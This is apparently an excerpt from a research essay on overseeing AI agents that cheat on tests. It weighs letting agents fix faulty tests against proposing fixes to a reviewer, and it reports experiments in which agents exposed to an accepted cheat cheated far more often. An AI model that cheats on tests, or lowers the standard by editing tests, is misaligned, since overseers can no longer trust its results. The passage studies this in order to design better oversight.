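A fixed standard makes it hard to correct faulty tests. If the standard is "pass every test" and one test is wrong, an agent that follows it faithfully has to cheat or fail. Letting the agent fix the test would again allow it to lower the standard. Having it propose the fix to someone else is safer but slower, and that person needs to understand the test well enough to judge the fix.

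Keeping all the evidence conflicts with hiding some of it to protect a judgment. Reviewers need to see rejected cheats to learn how agents cheat and to check that the rejections were fair. But Vaid's results suggest that other workers do worse after seeing them, and Vaid proposes testing whether removing a rejected cheat from the shared record would stop it from spreading. Two of the experiments give some reason to think it might. In one, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. In the other, a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and the difference largely disappeared (39% compared with 32%).

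A designer could keep the full record for reviewers and show workers only part of it. The workers then couldn't check whether the hidden part contained a cheat or a legitimate objection. Whoever chooses what they see should therefore have no stake in the team's score, and should give an outside reviewer a list of everything withheld.
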